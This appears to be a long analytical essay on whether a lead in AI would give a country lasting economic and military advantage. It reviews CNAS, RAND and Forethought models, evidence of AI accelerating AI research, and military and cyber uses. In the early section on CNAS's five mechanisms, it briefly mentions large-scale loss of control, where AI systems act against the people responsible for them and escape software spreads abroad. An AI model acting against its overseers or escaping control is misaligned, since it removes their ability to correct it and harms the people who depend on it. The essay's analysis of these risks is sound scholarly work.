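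The United States lost its nuclear monopoly sooner than it expected. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, helped the Soviet Union build a close copy of the Nagasaki design by 1949.

This record supports the second premise, with two reservations. First, American leaders chose not to threaten war while they had the chance, though some people urged them to, and a more ruthless government might have gained more from the same lead. Second, a bomb can only destroy or threaten to destroy, whereas AI can also raise output, find weaknesses in networks and improve other weapons, so a state could benefit from an AI lead without frightening anyone.

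### Five ways AGI could change a state's power

*Superpowers and AGI* extends the question from past technologies to human-level AI. In it, CNAS sets out five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
2. more influence over the information that people around the world receive;
3. new military capabilities;
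4. misalignment or loss of control on a large scale, when AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them;
5. political effects that follow from the other changes.

The first three are the usual reasons for wanting to lead. The fourth would weaken the state that suffered it, and perhaps its rivals too, since software that escapes control could spread to other countries. The fifth could strengthen or weaken a state. A government that grew rich from AI might gain support, but mass unemployment could divide the country and turn voters against the technology. Because of this danger, CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

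A state can gain through one mechanism and lose through another. A state that rushes AI into every ministry, for example, may grow faster but also run a greater risk of losing control. The country with the most capable AI could therefore become weaker than a cautious rival with a slightly worse model.

A technological lead may not turn into national power if it fails either of CNAS's two conditions, usefulness and cost. If an AI system designs an excellent missile for a country whose factories are already full, the design adds nothing to the country's arsenal until it builds another factory. A system that does an analyst's job fails on cost if the computing power it needs costs more than the analyst. Moonshot's halt to new subscriptions after the launch of Kimi K3 is a mild version of this.

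CNAS describes its method as informed speculation, and the framework does not estimate how often a technological lead would fail to turn into national power. The cost condition may not remain an obstacle for long, because the price of a given level of AI ability tends to fall. CNAS does not assume that a lead will fade on its own, and it recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

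### Who is adopting AI?

If use matters more than invention, the United States looks less secure than it did in the comparison of models. CFR cites a Microsoft report that ranks it only 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, which both invested heavily in fast internet and digital training, were among the leaders. Across the countries in the report, use rose from 15.1 percent of people in the first half of the year to 16.3 percent in the second. At that pace, use would take 14 more years to reach half the population, though new technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster.

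The ranking counts users and does not measure what they do with AI. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay counts as much as an engineer who uses AI to redesign a factory. Ding's theory is about uses like the engineer's, so surveys of firms are better evidence for it.

CFR cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which 27 percent did not use AI, 33 percent used it infrequently, 31 percent moderately and only 7 percent significantly. The most common obstacle to wider use was a lack of AI skills, followed by incompatibility with existing systems. This is what Ding would expect. Europe's difficulty goes beyond its lack of frontier developers, because even the best American model does not help a firm much if nobody there knows how to use it.

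The evidence on China is older and mixed. Ding argued in 2023 that China was much worse at diffusion than most accounts suggested, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. In his book, he finds that China trails the United States in software engineering skills and in businesses' use of technology, and concludes that the United States is better placed to spread AI through its economy. Yet Kang, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, points to another figure in the book, that some 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher productivity rather than from more workers, machines or schooling. An economy can hardly do that for three decades without being good at absorbing technology. China also has cheap and capable open-weight models, and its government works to build public enthusiasm for AI.

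American firms can change their staff and working hours more easily than firms in most other rich countries, an advantage the Microsoft ranking doesn't capture. CFR expects this flexibility to speed up AI adoption but also to make job losses sharper. Europe might adopt AI more slowly and with less upheaval, which could turn out to be better if a backlash in the United States led to restrictions.

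So far, AI adoption has had little visible effect on national output anywhere. Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that American productivity growth had picked up years earlier for other reasons and that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun. Forecasts vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 points a year to growth in labour productivity, or almost 20 percent over a decade. The two estimates use different measures, but a gap this large mostly reflects disagreement about how many tasks AI will take over and how well it will do them.

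Middle powers have the most to gain if Ding is right. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Singapore's high rate of AI use makes this plausible for small, well-run states. It is less clear that a large country such as India, or the European Union with its 27 governments, could move as quickly.

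### AI that does the work of adoption

All of this history concerns technologies that people had to install. People had to redesign factories around electric motors and train the workers, so a country needed engineers, who took a generation to educate. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is fundamentally different because it replaces workers and can drive its own diffusion.

They only pose the question, but it is easy to argue for a yes. The European firms' two main obstacles were skills and compatibility. An AI agent that writes software can connect a new model to an old accounting system and explain the result to the staff. Once one such agent works, a company can run a thousand copies as soon as it has the compute, so the supply of engineers would grow with the supply of chips rather than graduates.

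Faster adoption would make short leads more valuable, so the gap between American and Chinese models could matter more even if it stayed the same. A six-month head start is 2.5 percent of the time a country needs to adopt a technology if adoption takes twenty years, but 25 percent if it takes two, so the same lead could matter ten times as much.

Several obstacles would remain. Someone has to give an AI agent access to a hospital's records or a bank's payments, and someone has to be liable for its mistakes. Factories and power lines take time to build. Models also cannot learn tacit knowledge from documents, because experienced workers never wrote it down. Gilli and Gilli concluded in 2018 that AI could complement human intuition in weapons design but not replace it. Models have improved so much since then that this conclusion may no longer hold, but even a very capable model needs access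 to the people, tests and machines from which engineers learn.

New companies could avoid some of these obstacles, because a firm that relies on AI from its first day has no old departments to reorganise. Germany benefited in a similar way when *Dreadnought* made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete. Economies where new firms can easily replace old ones would therefore adopt AI fastest, which favours the United States over most of Europe.

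Much depends on how much compute AI needs to do the work of adoption. If it takes the best models running at enormous scale, the United States could use its lead in compute to adopt AI much faster than anyone else, which would seriously weaken the second premise. If cheap open-weight agents are good enough, they would speed up adoption in Europe, China and the middle powers as well, and the American advantage would be smaller. An early sign that AI had begun to do this work would be fewer European firms reporting skill shortages, without a matching rise in the number of people they train.

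## Could an economic lead from AI keep growing?

If AI leads fade as earlier technological leads did, rivals have time to catch up, but an AI lead might instead keep growing. A country whose AI can do research and run factories could buy more AI labour as it got richer, which would speed up its growth and let it buy still more. Its rivals would continue to copy its technology, but perhaps too slowly to keep up. This possibility is the main theoretical challenge to the second premise of the persistence argument.

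If a country's economic lead kept widening beyond a rival's reach, it would have what RAND calls a decisive economic advantage. It would have far more resources than its rivals, though not necessarily the weapons or the wish to dominate them. The lead could also grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow "complete world domination".

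### Growth that speeds up with size

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. It could not do so under ordinary exponential growth. If two economies both grow by 2.3 percent a year, each doubles about every 30 years, and the one that starts twice as large stays twice as large.

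Davidson expects AGI that can do physical as well as mental work to break this pattern. Today a country can turn its output into more machines but not directly into more workers. With AGI it could build both, and doubling its machines and AI workers would double its output. With that alone, the economy would grow at a constant rate. But some of the AI workers would do research, so technology would improve faster as the economy grew, and the growth rate would rise.

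To illustrate this, he uses a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t).

Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the time in years and k is a constant. At every moment the growth rate equals k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. With k = 0.05 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the gap develops like this:

| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Ratio |
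|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.0 | 5% | 2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 20% | 1.3 | 7% | 3 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 100% | 1.8 | 9% | 11 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, so it can describe only a limited period. Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to make up the vast majority of the world economy. He thinks output could double within weeks at the limits of technology, but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

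### Trade, supply chains and copying

Countries that trade with each other grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

He considers it plausible that AI would take the United States past that threshold, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. He says a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent of world output. The United States already produces about a quarter, and eight times that would exceed the world total, so the factor of eight presumably applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States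 73 percent. America and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to build the machines that print the most advanced chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, in which case a leader that had produced most of the world's output would still be ahead. He adds that the leader could decouple gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms of trade.

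The example depends on everyone losing the same share of their output. Suppose the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output and the others produce 40. If the leader loses two thirds of its output and the others lose one third of theirs, the leader has 20 units left and the others have about 27, which puts the leader below the threshold. Davidson's point about time is stronger, because if economies double every year, they may soon recover from even a severe loss of output.

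The objection he finds hardest to answer is that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies others had already developed. AI developers copy each other too. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model improved with more computation at the time of answering, and that was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also distil a leader's models, and foreign engineers can take apart any robot they can buy. To prevent all this, a government would have to forbid many profitable sales, and its own companies would resist.

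AI companies would also want to work abroad. AI that supplies mental labour is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and people who can work with their hands, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson expects American AI to show German workers how to build better machines in German factories. The new machines would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several AI companies competed for this business, German manufacturers could keep much of the profit, but a single American monopolist could take most of it. The number of American sellers may therefore matter as much to Europe's position as the size of the American lead.

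A small change to the growth equation shows how much copying has to achieve. Suppose each country's growth rate depends on its own output plus a fraction d of the other's, because it learns that fraction of what the other discovers. The difference between their growth rates is then

k × (1 − d) × (difference in output).

If every discovery reaches both countries, d is 1 and their relative size never changes. If d is 0.9, the larger country still pulls away, but more slowly. To catch up, the smaller country needs another advantage, such as the ability to copy a technology for much less than it cost to invent, which is how Japan and China caught up.

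Davidson also considers whether outgrowing others would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal players left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. The 51 might foresee this and never start. He replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The worry is more serious for an alliance. The United States produces about half the output of a bloc with its allies, so once the bloc had outgrown China, it might be able to outgrow Europe.

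He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also attempt this. The leading country could then make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth.

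### Can followers copy fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast of very rapid AI progress, disagreed in the comments on Davidson's essay. He argued that a leader would hardly need to stop its technology from spreading, because people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI made a country's technology advance 100 times faster than normal, a rival that took a year to copy a product would be a century of ordinary progress behind. He added that leaks would become rarer because few people would still know the secrets.

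Davidson replied that followers would have AI as well. Copiers have clues that the inventor lacked, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as it speeds up invention. Kokotajlo answered that the followers' AI would be older and much weaker. If progress were 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the normal rate. He thought even a small country with such a lead could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

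Davidson accepted that the advantage would be very large while software was improving that fast. But he thought the burst of software progress might end before the leader had built many new factories, which would give others time to get equally good AI. Companies with scarce equipment and knowledge, such as ASML, could also demand a large share of the gains in return for cooperating. Kokotajlo expected software progress and factory construction to overlap.

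Much of this disagreement depends on how fast robots and factories can multiply. Davidson estimates that after AGI, the stock of physical capital would double in about a year. At that pace, a six-month head start makes the leader's stock 1.4 times as large as it would otherwise be. If the stock doubles every month, the same head start makes it 64 times as large. The American lead over China in public models is two to seven months, which could be trivial or decisive depending on the doubling time, and nobody can measure that yet.

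### RAND's model of a widening lead

Davidson's argument needs an economy that grows explosively. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, looks for other ways in which a lead could widen. The model has a leader and a follower, each either a country or a bloc, and tracks four gaps between them:

- Δx, the quality of their technology;
- Δz, how far AI adds to their effective labour;
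- Δh, their hardware for running AI;
- Δκ, their other capital per person.

Each gap is a difference between logarithms. Zero means parity, 0.7 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The gap in income per person is

Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz),

where 0.3 is capital's usual share of national income. Suppose the leader's technology is 20 percent better and its use of AI gives it 30 percent more effective labour. Its income is then about 37 percent higher at first. The higher returns attract investment, and once capital has adjusted fully, the income lead reaches 56 percent.

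Sytsma gives the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months. After the head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

- change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × (gap in AI actually running);
- change in Δz = λz × Δz + ρ × Δx − τ × (shortage of hardware);
- change in Δh = λh × Δh + μ × Δy.

The three λ values give the rate at which each gap would grow or shrink by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks. At −0.14, imitation halves it about every five years. The other parameters link the gaps. Developers learn from AI in use (β), better AI spreads more widely (ρ), and a richer country buys more hardware (μ). If the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, τ determines how strongly the shortage holds it back.

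When λx is positive, a lead in technology makes itself larger, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. But a lead can also widen when λx is negative. If hardware is plentiful, it widens when

βρ > λx × λz.

The left side is the strength of a loop in which wider use improves the technology and better technology leads to wider use. The right side is the strength of imitation and saturation, which close the gaps. If hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the condition becomes

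βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

In that case the leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI, learns from it and earns still more. Applied to three of the report's illustrative cases, the conditions give these results:

| Case | βρ | λx × λz | With plentiful hardware | βμ | λx × (λh + μ) | With scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | gap closes | 0.0005 | 0.06 | gap closes |
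| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | gap widens | 0.09 | 0.02 | gap widens |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | gap widens | 0.01 | 0.015 | gap closes |

In the "scaling wall" scenario, AI progress slows and imitation is fast, so the lead fades whatever happens to hardware. In the "development flywheel" scenario, imitation is almost as fast, but developers learn so much from AI in use that the lead still grows. A hardware shortage only slows that growth.

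In the "stable gap" case, the lead shrinks only while the leader is short of hardware. Even then, the gap, measured in logarithms, takes about 32 years to halve, so it looks stable over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. With plentiful hardware, the gap would double about every five years. A country in this position could therefore turn a shrinking lead into a growing one by building enough data centres.

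### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs fell into eight groups, according to the length of the head start and whether capital adjusted quickly or slowly. In every group, 20 to 24 percent of runs converged, meaning the lead eventually faded, while 39 to 62 percent reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the two sides converged.

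Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. In nearly all the others, the leader spent its income on scarce hardware. Only two runs reached the gap through learning and wider use alone, because leaders relying on those usually ran short of hardware first.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its construction of infrastructure. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table gives the share of extreme cases in which each response prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

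| Follower's response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to stop an explosion, it delayed the 100-fold gap by little more than a year. Earlier denial worked more often, but still only about a quarter of the time.

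These figures also assume that the follower has something it can deny the leader. The United States and its allies now control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. China could hardly impose full-stack denial on America. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have much more leverage if they wanted to use it.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The share of simulation runs that end in a given outcome is not the probability of that outcome, because it depends on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 62.5 percent of that range, so an intelligence explosion is an assumption in most runs. With the ranges chosen for the other parameters, any positive λx makes the lead grow, so these runs could not have converged.

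About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had an intelligence explosion (a positive λx), and 1,942 of these, nearly four in five, reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 other runs did, about one in twenty, and more than half converged. For a reader who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, the model mildly supports the second premise.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months and that automated research would make this progress four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives imitation, so the leader pulls ahead by about 0.5 log points a year. But λx multiplies the existing gap, so a value of 0.50 produces that rate only when the leader's technology is already 2.7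 times as good. Beyond that point the model makes the leader pull away ever faster, which the calculation does not justify.

The choice of numbers also affects the intervention results. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so λx still stays above zero across 88 percent of its positive range. Denial fails against most explosions largely because the assumed policy is small relative to the assumed explosion. Its 92.8 percent success rate in the other cases comes from only about 80 runs.

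"Divergence" in the model can also be slight. In the runs where the lead kept growing but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. That is a smaller gap than the current one between the United States and China, whose economies differ in size by a factor of about 1.5 at market exchange rates. A lead can therefore meet the formal definition of a decisive economic advantage while it is still too small to alarm other governments.

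Other simplifications are harder to assess. The model's two economies do not trade goods or services, so the follower cannot buy the leader's AI or sell anything to the leader. Sytsma notes that trade could either widen or narrow the gap. The strength of imitation also stays the same however far the follower falls behind. If copying became easier as the gap grew, some leads that grow without limit in the model would eventually stop growing, though they would still be large.

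### Why growth might stay slow

The model's strongest assumption is that AI can replace human labour completely. Economists who expect slower growth usually start by rejecting this assumption. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit the whole economy, and improving AI at other tasks helps less and less.

When essential tasks still require people, growth slows and having the best AI gives a country less of an economic advantage. Suppose AI does half of all tasks instantly, while people must do the other half and nothing can substitute for it. Output doubles because everyone can move to the remaining tasks, but better AI cannot raise it further. If a rival country's AI does the automated tasks only ten times as fast as people, the rival's output rises by a factor of 1.8, leaving the leader just 10 percent ahead.

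Prices have a similar effect. Farming became many times more productive in the twentieth century, but food also became cheaper and took a smaller share of spending, so further gains on farms added little to total output. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2017. Acemoglu's low productivity forecast similarly rests on how few tasks AI would profitably take over.

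An economist who expects AGI in the strict sense can answer that machines would do the other half of the tasks as well, which would remove the ceiling. Sytsma also works out a version of the model in which people and AI are imperfect substitutes. In that version, a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but AI adds less to income while people still do much of the work. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether there will be essential work that AI and robots cannot do, and for how long. AI's small effect on national output so far is weak evidence of what systems that can do nearly everything would add.

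### Has the feedback begun?

If a lead in AI helps its holder extend that lead, the effect should appear first in AI research. The best evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a broad index of capabilities have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

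The estimate is very uncertain. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine it.

Anthropic's employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this estimate little weight because people judge their own productivity gains badly, and a faster researcher does not make the whole company equally faster. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examines a related figure, that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. If half of a researcher's work is coding and every project also needs the other half, even instant coding can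 at most double the number of finished projects. So either much of the extra code is worth less than the code people used to write, or other work limits researchers less than this example assumes.

Something other than feedback may explain Anthropic's jump. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents with that jump, because agents were then too weak. Anthropic's jump came a year later and was about the same size, so Anthropic may just have adopted the same training method later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this explanation some support, since it found acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models.

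METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, so its estimate deserves more weight, though perhaps not the full 80 percent. The next year of data should help distinguish between the explanations, because a new training method raises the pace once, while feedback should make it keep rising.

OpenAI's figures look more dramatic but are weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular uses. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. OpenAI credits the faster fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed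 meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

The timing supports that account. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. That slow period makes the recent improvement look steeper. Loss also misses much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

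Tests of individual research tasks show that AI helps, but unevenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October 2026. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's ability to do real work is growing much more slowly than benchmarks suggest.

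Cost also limits the feedback. In July 2026, METR asked six AI models to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made very efficient. Human experts spent about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain, and the AI models were better value only on budgets below $3,300 at most, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best, Opus 4.8, achieved a gain of about 1.5 percent. Companies have since released stronger models, so that budget limit is probably higher now.

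AI is therefore probably speeding up AI research, by a factor closer to two than to twelve. People still direct the work, and forecasts differ on when AI could replace them. But faster research at American companies is not enough to make λx positive, because λx describes the gap between two countries. If AI helps Chinese developers equally, neither country gains on the other.

A one-sided acceleration would soon become visible. If American developers began to progress twice as fast and Chinese developers did not, a four-month lag would grow to eight months within a year. But estimates of the gap between public American and Chinese models have risen only slightly or fallen. Either the feedback is still weak, or Chinese developers benefit from it too, or the growing lead is in models that American companies have not released. The last possibility is serious because METR's estimate of Anthropic's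 acceleration relies partly on unreleased models.

Whether only one side gets this help depends partly on secrecy. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a small, private version of the effort to block diffusion that Davidson thinks a leading country would need. But OpenAI published its loss figures the same month, even though it knew they would show competitors where it stood.

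## Would an AI lead bring military superiority despite nuclear weapons?

The third premise of the persistence argument is that nuclear deterrence limits what a military lead can achieve. A country that outgrew its rivals would still struggle to conquer one that could destroy its cities in return. AI already helps armed forces choose targets and break into networks, and these abilities matter in any war that stays below the nuclear level. The premise fails only if AI also lets one state destroy or block another's nuclear forces.

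### AI in Ukraine, Iran and China

The largest reported effects come from Ukraine, which has no frontier AI of its own. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, puts Ukrainian output at 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day and attributes 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties to drones. Ukraine claims more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and about 180,000 targets hit in May 2026. These counts come from one side and measure the effect of drones, an unknown part of which is due to AI. Software picks out targets in satellite images, drone video and footage from hacked cameras, and it increasingly steers drones when jamming cuts the link to their pilots. The steering software runs on cheap chips, so a lead of a few months in frontier models makes little difference to it.

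The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied more on frontier AI. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map and suggests which aircraft or missile could strike each target. Its language model was Anthropic's Claude. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

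Estimates of how much work the software saves vary widely. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps with about 20 targeting staff matched a celebrated team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, a hundredfold reduction. An unnamed official credited computer vision with a tenfold gain in speed and language models with a further fivefold gain, or fiftyfold in total. Rudaw quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying that one person now does in two weeks what took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, which implies a 650- to 1,300-fold reduction in labour. Palantir sells the system, and neither the company nor the Pentagon would comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how it performed in the war.

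Maven could apparently process targets much faster than American forces could hit them. With language models it processed up to 5,000 targets a day, according to a *Washington Post* report that Rudaw cites, but American forces hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They either lacked the aircraft and missiles to strike more or had run short of targets worth striking, and in both cases a better model would have added little.

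Faster targeting also leaves people less time to notice an outdated map. On the first day a cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. Officials blamed human error, and Klare considers it unclear whether AI contributed.

Some people who expect AI to bring overwhelming superiority point to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition defeated one of the world's largest armies with few losses. Negele and colleagues note that critics reply that Iraq's army was also poorly trained, poorly led and isolated. The Iran war seems to support the critics. Ferguson calls it a defeat for the United States in one passage and a stalemate in another, and blames a shortage of cheap drones and of defences against them. If either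 description is right, a large lead in AI was not enough for the United States to defeat a country that had neither frontier AI nor nuclear weapons.

Evidence on the Chinese armed forces is more limited, because China has not fought a war since 1979. Ferguson thinks that China leads in the software that controls drone swarms. Chinese companies have flown more than 30,000 coordinated drones in a single light show, but those drones did not face jamming or enemy fire. China also lacks the combat data that Ukraine and the United States can use to train military AI, though it probably gets some from Russia and Iran.

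### Cyber operations and the head start from Mythos

A lead in models matters soonest in cyber operations, because an attack on a network is itself software and needs no factory.

Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, wrote in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could reportedly find and exploit thousands of previously unknown flaws in software that banks, communications and water systems depend on. He heard financial leaders and central bankers bring up the model in private as often as slow growth or debt. Anthropic restricted the release so that the organisations with access could repair their systems first.

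Early access of this kind helps defenders repair flaws before attackers find them, but a government can also keep some flaws secret and use them for its own attacks. Either advantage is short-lived. A senior American official told Kempe that OpenAI and Google were not far behind, and Epoch AI's latest estimate is that Chinese open-weight models are only six to seven months behind in hacking.

Half a year is enough time for a cloud company that can update all its servers in days to repair its software, but too short for a water utility whose control software has not changed in ten years. A published repair can even make slow organisations less safe, because attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. A restricted release therefore protects organisations that act quickly but leaves the others exposed once rivals catch up.

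It is unclear who gains in the long run. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon observes that if both sides have equally good AI, both also get better at finding intruders in their networks. Each would still worry that the other had tampered with its systems, which would make any complicated attack riskier to start. He thinks this would slightly favor peace. A one-sided advantage would be more dangerous, because a state that could disable an enemy's communications while keeping its own networks secure might win conventional battles quickly.

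### What software cannot quickly replace

Such a state would still need weapons and people to fight. American missiles can cost millions of dollars each, and factories make only hundreds or thousands of each type a year. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to acquire 300,000 drones by 2027. Ferguson compares this with the ten million Ukraine expected to produce in 2026 and the 8 to 15 million he expected Chinese manufacturers to make. The Chinese figure appears to include civilian drones, but factories that make those can also make military ones. China also builds more than half of the world's merchant ships by tonnage, while the United States builds well under 1 percent, so China could replace lost ships much faster.

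Forces also have to learn to use what they get, which is the organisational half of Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory. Richard Danzig, a former American navy secretary, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it (*AI and International Security*, OpenAI, 2026).

AI might weaken the industrial limit by making weapons cheaper. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s it could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold, even without better robots. His evidence includes the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace:

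| Type of spending | Share of the total | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | mostly engineers' work |
| Administration and sales | 21–22% | almost entirely office work |
| Production | 31–51% | office and manual work, materials, components |

If AI made everything in the first two rows free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach Pimpale's factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by two thirds to four fifths. Pimpale expects components to get cheaper as well, since much of their price pays for design and testing. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But design is a larger share of costs at young rocket companies than for a missile that a factory has made for twenty years. A factor of three seems easier to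 defend than a factor of ten.

Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AI could be a much more efficient arms industry for whoever first learns to organise one. The United States has better models for this, but China has more factories where it could use AI.

### What a disarming strike would need

A bigger arsenal of conventional weapons does not remove an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear ones. To do that, an attacker would have to achieve several things almost simultaneously:

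1. find and destroy the enemy's missile submarines;
2. find and destroy the launchers that it moves around by road;
3. destroy its missile silos before they fire;
4. disrupt the command networks that would carry the order to retaliate;
5. intercept any missiles that the enemy still manages to launch.

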